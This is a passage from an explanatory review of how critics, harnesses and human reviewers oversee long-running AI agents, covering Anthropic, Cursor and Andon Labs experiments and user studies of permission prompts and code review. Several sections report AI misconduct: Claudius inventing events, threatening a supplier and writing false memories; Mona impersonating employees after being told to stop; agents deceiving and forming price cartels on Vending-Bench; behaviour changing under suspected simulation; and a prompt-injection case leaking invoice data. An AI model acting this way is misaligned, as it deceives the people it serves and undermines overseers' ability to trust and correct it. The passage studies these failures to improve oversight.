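Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making simple video games. It later used a simplified harness to build a music production program. The table gives the times and costs listed by the software company Nextpoint.

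| Build | Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker, full harness | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program, simplified harness | Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The full harness cost 22 times as much as the single agent and took 18 times as long. The single agent's games didn't respond to input because the code defining the characters wasn't properly connected to the code running the game. The harness produced a game the engineer could play, although the character overlapped a platform and a high wall blocked the way through one level.

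This comparison covers only one build of each kind, and the evaluator wasn't the only difference between them. The planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, far more than the single agent attempted. The $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, but Anthropic didn't test whether the best of those would have worked.

The specification kept the work coherent by giving the builder a fixed goal, and the files preserved what the agents had agreed. An earlier version of the harness also restarted the agent with a written handover, which was no longer necessary with Opus 4.5. The evaluator mainly raised quality by finding features that looked finished but didn't work. It also helped keep the work coherent by checking each sprint against criteria based on the specification, and Anthropic credits it with keeping the application in line with the plan. A critic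 that uses the whole program can also notice when two parts don't fit together.

Anthropic's experiments with website design show the evaluator's effect on quality more clearly, because they involved no long plan. The evaluator scored each page on overall design, originality, craft and functionality, and the builder revised it 5 to 15 times, which took up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer often preferred a page from the middle of the series to the last one.

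Even the first page, made before any feedback, was noticeably better than one made without the criteria, so some of the benefit came from telling the builder what good work looked like. Huang and colleagues had similarly found that a fuller request could improve the output more than Self-Refine's revisions did. Mentioning "museum quality" in the criteria also had the side effect of making the designs resemble one another.

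### Why a newer model needed fewer checks

The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. This is closer to an experiment, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, so the model changed too.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluator's review to the end of the build. The builder worked coherently on the music program for more than two hours without the sprints that Opus 4.5 had needed. The engineer kept the planner because without it the builder started coding straight away and made an application with fewer features.

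The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that the new model could do reliably alone. This agrees with the formula for feedback during a run, since a critic has fewer failures to recover when the agent is better. The evaluator remained useful on harder tasks. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In the next round, it found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything. It couldn't judge the music, because Claude can't hear.

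Anthropic concludes that developers should retest each part of a harness when a new model arrives. A check that was essential for one model may only add cost for the next, so the reasons for using a particular critic can become outdated within months.

### Cursor's planners, workers and judge

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has tried a similar division of labour with hundreds of agents on one project. Lin described the first results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, because most were waiting for access to the file. After Cursor fixed this, the agents still chose small, safe changes and left the hard problems to others, much like the teams in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues.

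Cursor then gave its agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without considering the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh, which was meant to prevent drift, in which an agent gradually loses sight of its goal. Cursor also tried an agent for quality control and resolving conflicts between changes, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

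In about a week, this system wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). By July, Lin judged that it "fell far short of polished software". The planners and fresh starts had kept hundreds of agents working on one goal, but the result was poor. A lack of quality control may be part of the reason, although a web browser is also far harder to build than a simple game maker.

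People still had work to do after such builds. In another project, agents spent more than three weeks converting Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another. The new code passed the automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports a more controlled comparison from July 2026. Cursor had its old system and a new one each build a version of the database program SQLite from the program's 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and didn't know about the tests Cursor would use to grade them. Each pair of runs used the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system passed more tests than the old one with all four combinations of models. The new system's scores ranged from 73% to 85%, and the old one's from 11% to 77%.

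A group of agents can lose coherence, as happened in the old system's worst run. Using xAI's Grok 4.5 model, the agents made more than 70,000 conflicting edits in less than two hours before Cursor paused the run. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old run also produced three separate packages for SQL, the language for querying databases, because planners duplicated one another's work.

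In the new system, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and the code refers back to them. If two documents conflict, another agent merges them. Some of Cursor's reviewing agents saw the full record of a worker's actions, some saw only the result, and others saw only the code. Some reviewers also used different models. Lin suspects that these reviews contributed a great deal, but Cursor also changed many other things, including the instructions and the software that combines the agents' edits. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the new system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the reviewers contributed.

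The comparison of the old and new systems also shows what an outcome critic can miss. With Fable 5 as the planner and a cheaper model as the worker, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. A critic that saw only the test results would have rated them equal, although the longer program would probably be much harder to maintain. The runs with the new system cost between $1,339 and $10,565, depending mainly on the models. *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* reports that Cursor offers customers a version of its earlier harness, so the company has an interest in these results.

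### Project Vend's first shop

A shop is harder to supervise than a software project, because no test suite can check whether a price was sensible, and sales are hard to reverse. In early 2025, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the products, set prices and talked to customers in Anthropic's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves. The shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes.

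The shop lost money. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which had become popular with the staff and which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Claudius got plenty of feedback but seldom changed its behaviour for long. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A customer told it that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero beside a fridge where the same drink was free, but it kept selling the drink. The comments were correct and specific, and in the first case Claudius agreed with them. The shop had nothing like the notes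 in Opera, which stay open until there is evidence that the agent has solved the problem.

Correction failed more dramatically over two days in 2025. On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

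When employees reminded Claudius that it was a language model, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal only after noticing that the date was April Fools' Day. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, in which the security team had explained the episode as a prank. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended. The false memory happened to help, but an agent that can write invented events into its notes may mislead itself later.

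### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which introduced newer models, better tools and a manager. The manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After Seymour Cash started, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items.

Seymour Cash was still a lenient critic. It turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers generously, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of a purchase, while a discount would have cost only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its manager.

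Both agents used the same underlying model, so they had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some nights, the agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence".

Anthropic gives more credit to tools and fixed procedures. In the first phase, Claudius often answered requests with a low price and an unrealistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to research both before replying. Prices and waiting times went up but were more realistic. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius could take payment before placing an order. Claudius had the procedure and the relevant facts in front of it every time, so these changes didn't depend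 on it remembering past mistakes.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Weekly losses became rare, but the models and instructions had also improved, and employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic changed the system throughout and acknowledges that the phases had no clear boundary. A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, was more successful than the manager. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

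People still reviewed important actions. Claudius could not make payments, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. This was like the permission prompts in coding agents, but for one kind of action instead of every step. Employees also stepped in when Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and when it announced that an employee had become chief executive.

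People outside the company were a harder test than friendly colleagues. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the system, and the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Forgotten decisions in Andon Labs' shops

Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the vending machines started to work reasonably well after about six months. In April 2026, the company moved on to larger businesses. An agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs a shop in San Francisco, and one called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Both hired human staff.

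Luna wrote an attendance policy for its employees and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it took no further action until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

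Each of Luna's warnings may have been reasonable by itself, but its actions no longer matched the policy it had written months before. A person did little more than ask Luna to look up that policy, so in this case they helped more by reminding it than by having better judgement.

*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking "the Board" when it is blocked or unsure. This saves the reviewers' time, but it works only when the agent can tell that it needs help, and an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to ask about it.

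Mona had similar trouble with its orders. In its first weeks, it bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). A stock list like the one in Project Vend might have prevented these mistakes.

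Some failures have causes other than memory. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing authority under the name of an Andon Labs employee, expecting officials to reply faster to a person. After people told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It may have applied the correction only to the first employee's name. To change later behaviour, reviewers may therefore have to state the rule as well as the mistake.

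Andon Labs later replaced Gemini, the Google model behind Mona, with GPT-5.5. Petersson thinks the café did better with GPT-5.5, but Gemini had run it during the unusual publicity of the opening, so the two periods aren't comparable. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate than Gemini, which had once agreed to a 99% discount. It made other mistakes, though. When the team asked it to justify the opening hours, it answered that they were ideal because the café had no sales outside them. The café had never been open at any other time, so its sales records couldn't show whether there was demand then.

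Neither business has made a profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. The forgotten policy and the repeated orders are clearer evidence of incoherent management than the poor sales, since shops run by people also fail.

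### Simulated businesses and repeated trials

Andon Labs has to simulate a business to repeat it many times. In its simulation, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine business. The current version simulates a year with unreliable and dishonest suppliers, and each model's score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The first Vending-Bench study, in 2025, found that every model had runs that went off course. An agent might wrongly conclude that an order had arrived, then get stuck repeating itself or give up. The Decoder reports that this happened regardless of context window size. A larger window alone might therefore not have prevented Mona's ordering mistakes.

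Newer models do far better, but they still trail people on a similar test. *MerchantBench* had eight models run a simulated online shop for 365 days, with 48 runs in total. Sales and supplier problems often had delayed effects, so the models had to revisit earlier decisions. The best model finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

A high score can also hide how an agent made its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models had used deception to increase their profits. Andon Labs found none of that deception in Opus 4.8, which also joined price cartels less often but earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 went back towards the earlier behaviour and found ways to justify it. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a July competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks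 for less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14.

These agents pursued their goal consistently, so their runs count as coherent. An outcome critic that scored only the final balance would have rewarded the broken agreement. A process critic that read the agent's messages could have flagged it, but only if its instructions covered honesty as well as profit.

An agent may behave differently when it suspects that it is in a simulation. Petersson describes a run in which Fable considered refusing a refund because a simulated customer couldn't be harmed. Andon Labs now tries to avoid this problem by copying a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's full history, and simulating what happens next. Agents in these copies seem less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

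Andon Labs first used the method on one of its AI-run radio stations. A listener had asked for a song associated with Nazi marches, and the station's agent, a Gemini model, had played it. The company copied the station and repeated the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. In some trials, Gemini's output mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but it played the song anyway.

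Andon Labs has used these copies to compare models. A developer could also use them to measure the effect of feedback, by copying a real run shortly before a mistake and continuing it many times with and without a critic's comment. For example, copies of Luna's shop from before Andon Labs stepped in could show how often Luna would have found its attendance policy without a reminder.

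## Experiments with human reviewers

Andon Labs got Luna to follow its own attendance policy again by reminding it. Researchers have studied how often such help works by comparing agents' results with and without it. In other experiments, they planted a mistake in an agent's work and recorded whether a reviewer noticed it. Help usually improves results when the helper knows something the agent doesn't. Reviewers who have to find the mistakes themselves miss many of them and are often confident that the work is fine.

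### Expert feedback on failed work

In *UpBench* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, tested giving agents one round of comments from experts. They used 322 simple jobs that Upwork clients had posted and paid for, such as translations, spreadsheets and financial reports. Highly rated freelancers set 5 to 20 criteria for each job, marked the agent's work against them and commented on each one. If the work failed any criterion labelled critical or important, the agent could try again using the comments.

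| Agent | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of comments | Share of second attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The comments and the second attempt together added 11 to 14 percentage points. Yi and colleagues didn't give the agents a second attempt without comments, so some of the gain may come from trying again. The experts also graded the second attempt on the criteria they had commented on, so the test favoured feedback. Only failed jobs got a second attempt, so the disruption rate was zero by design.

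Even so, about four in five second attempts in *UpBench* failed. Most models in *RefineBench*, by contrast, could fix nearly all the faults in a written answer when given a list of them. The *UpBench* agents had few tools and no web access, so they may have understood comments that they could not act on.

### Help when the agent asks

In *UpBench*, a person had to check every job. An agent that worked alone and asked for help only when it was stuck would take less of people's time. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that works this way on web tasks. The user can also comment on the agent's plan before work begins.

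The researchers tested it on 162 GAIA tasks with language models playing the user. One simulated user was the same model as the agent, GPT-4o, but had a plan for the task written by a person. The other was a more capable model, o4-mini, without the plan. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 51.9% with the informed user and 42.6% with the more capable one. It asked the informed user for help in 10% of tasks, about once in each of those tasks, and the more capable user in 4.3% of tasks.

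These figures understate how much the simulated user helped. Requests in 10% of tasks could add at most 10 points to the success rate, but the rate rose by almost 22 points. Most of the remaining gain probably came from the simulated user's comments on plans and from answers it supplied. It gave an answer when the agent finished without one, which happened in 18% of tasks with the informed user. The written plans often contained the correct answer, so some of these successes are weak evidence of the agent's ability.

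Real people have also worked with web agents in smaller tests. In case studies on five websites, *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) let people pause the agent, reject its next step or take over. People and agent together completed 95% of the tasks, with people performing 15.2% of the steps. Because people could take over at any point, they could do the hardest steps themselves, so the 95% measures how well the pair performed, not how well the agent used advice.

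The timing of requests matters to users as well. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) tested a browser extension that asks for input only when a model predicts the user would want to step in. In a preliminary study, users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier collaborative agent. The ratings covered factors such as effort and sense of control, so they don't show that the agent completed more tasks.

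#### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent has to recognise that it needs help before it can ask for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They worked at Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, and created three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, which supplied a missing detail only if the agent asked about that gap.

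The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Databases, all details given | Databases, had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Coding, all details given | Coding, had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
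| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Success falls so steeply partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If it asks about each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, it resolves all four in 13% of attempts. Success would fall less on a real task with one missing detail. Only 26% to 57% of the agents' questions were about a real gap, depending on the model and the kind of task.

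A round of questions before work begins would not solve the problem, because most gaps in the database tasks became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for well-aimed questions. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds of task it had not trained on.

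### Approving one action at a time

A permission prompt stops the agent before it acts, so a person doesn't have to rely on the agent to recognise a problem. The prompt helps only if the person reads it carefully enough to refuse a dangerous action. The largest experiment on this, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared people with the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default.

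Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which gives the full breakdown:

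| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had reviewed every command that the check allowed, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, rather than the 937 that the check blocked alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. The commands that got past the check were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

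About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after at least 50 other prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

The design has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have harmed them, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. The published results for this experiment don't include how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, but it may be smaller or larger in real work.

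#### What the prompt shows

Reviewers cannot recognise some dangerous actions from the permission request alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full rows.

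They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
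| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, which also more than doubled the time they needed. The statement of the overall effect may have helped further. In the invoice example, reviewers would read that the file came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. But after allowing for differences between people and scenarios, the statement's plausible effect ranged from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With or without the statement, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Such chains are likely to be more common in long runs.

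Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Their only task was to judge requests, and half of them were unsafe. A programmer who sees dozens of harmless prompts in the middle of other work has much less reason to expect an unsafe request.

#### Rules set in advance

Asking reviewers for approval less often may help if frequent prompts wear them down. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one way to do this with 113 people who weren't software professionals. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to decide whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automated review. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"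 separately for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules let through about 60% of the unwanted actions. Its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed every action and 14.5 points lower than that of the automated review. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They individually approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically.

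Fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions, at least over 18 actions. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Unlike in Anthropic's experiment, approving each action individually worked about as well as the automated review. The actions had everyday consequences people could understand, such as spending money, whereas a dangerous computer command can look much like a harmless one.

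### Checking an agent's answer

A reviewer who waits until the agent has finished is interrupted less often but has more to examine. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington on how to present that material. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

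In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. The system showed every step, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three got the correct answer. Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

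The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a cited summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each display had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

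People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still carry one out badly. The specification instead focuses reviewers on what must be true of the answer. It took longest to use, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others, and participants using it returned to the full record more often.

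The third study combined the specification and the full record in a new display that linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged four finished answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

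The new display did make people faster. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. The display also made them more confident, especially when they were mistaken. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, all these effects are uncertain, but a display that makes people more confident without helping them catch more errors could lead them to check less.

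The tick marks beside the requirements may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers created the display by hand from the agent's own record, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A separate critic might have questioned some of those claims.

### Finding hidden defects in code

Reviewers have more ways to test software than to test an answer about aquarium prices. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers use these methods. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that caused the automatic checks to fail in two others, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

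They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far each review got.

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The person checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The person tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the person didn't recognise it | 5 |
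| The person recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed it after a targeted test | 26 |
| The person fixed it in another way | 2 |

Most people who missed a defect had therefore done some checking. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have revealed this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should be zero. To find the defect by testing, the reviewer first had to think of this possible error.

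In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

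#### What improved in the second round

Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had really performed. They then fixed 51.4% of the hidden defects, up from 27.8%.

In both rounds, the reviewers went beyond the required checks in about 92% of tasks with a hidden defect. But the share of these tasks in which they tested a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They also became better at interpreting their tests. When a test exposed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

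One participant said that after failing a task they had felt sure of, they suspected there might be a trap and checked more thoroughly. Showing reviewers what they missed could therefore be useful training. Everyone saw their results, though, so practice with the tasks might explain some of the improvement. Seeing the results barely changed people's confidence, which averaged 4.2 out of 5 on hidden-defect tasks in the first round and 4.1 in the second.

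A visible failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it is a problem for long runs, where a reviewer may see many correct results between faults.

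The hidden defects also varied in difficulty. People fixed 75% of those in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The tasks were short, and one in three contained a hidden defect. In a large project, a reviewer would have far more code to examine and might expect fewer defects.

### Reviewing a plan and its assumptions

Developers can give feedback on a plan before the agent writes any code, but a plan can look sound while depending on a guess. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, built a system that makes the agent list the assumptions in its plan. The agent labels each one as supported by evidence in the code, based on an outside source, to be tested later or unsupported. It also explains important decisions and ends each phase of the plan with completion criteria. Developers can comment on any part, reject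 an assumption or change the criteria.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had 16 developers plan one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The features were for a real bookmark manager that none of the developers knew. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary mode.

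Developers used the extra time to make more requests about the substance of the work. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times without it, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with it and 7 times without. They made fewer requests about how the plan was presented. They sent plans back for revision 21 times in each condition.

They felt more in control with Waypoint, better able to judge the assumptions, and more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unchanged. But they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. As with the new display for checking answers, people felt readier to rely on the agent without a measurable gain in understanding. With so few questions, the quiz could have missed a modest improvement. Felder and colleagues didn't plant any false assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether listing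 assumptions helps reviewers catch a wrong one.

Agents then implemented all 32 plans without further human input. The researchers traced 51 developer requests that were in the accepted plans and called for something specific in the finished work. The agents followed 31 of the 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 in the ordinary ones. Six of the seven lapses with ordinary plans involved tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery that the agent had promised but didn't carry out. Waypoint may have prevented such lapses by requiring the agent to record evidence for each criterion. If so, part of the benefit came from later checking. The two sets of requests also differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

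The finished code gives less reason to favour either method. All 32 implementations passed every test the researchers wrote for the features, and so did 16 that agents built without a plan. The tests covered mainly the database and server, and one implementation passed although the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. With Waypoint, agents added an average of 7.6 test cases instead of 3.3, but implementation took 21.7 minutes instead of 15.0 and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29. The current models apparently needed little help from a plan for features this small. Larger features, which leave the agent more to assume, would better test whether the reviewer's extra ten minutes are worthwhile.

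## How people supervise agents in early deployment

Experiments with planted mistakes measure what reviewers can catch, while usage records show how people supervise agents on their own projects, where nobody has marked the wrong actions in advance. Most of these records come from coding agents, and many come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent.

### Approvals and interruptions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands in a coding session are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention, since professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions.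 As for the rejected plans, some may have been sound, with users simply preferring another approach.

Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the remaining requests, and people refused an even smaller share of the agent's actions overall.

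Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

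Factors other than practice may contribute to the difference. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the start.

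People interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the person supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the person already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

#### Who stops the work

Anthropic also found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic concludes that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty but warns that it may not ask at the right moments. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, agents often failed to ask about gaps in their instructions,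 which supports this warning.

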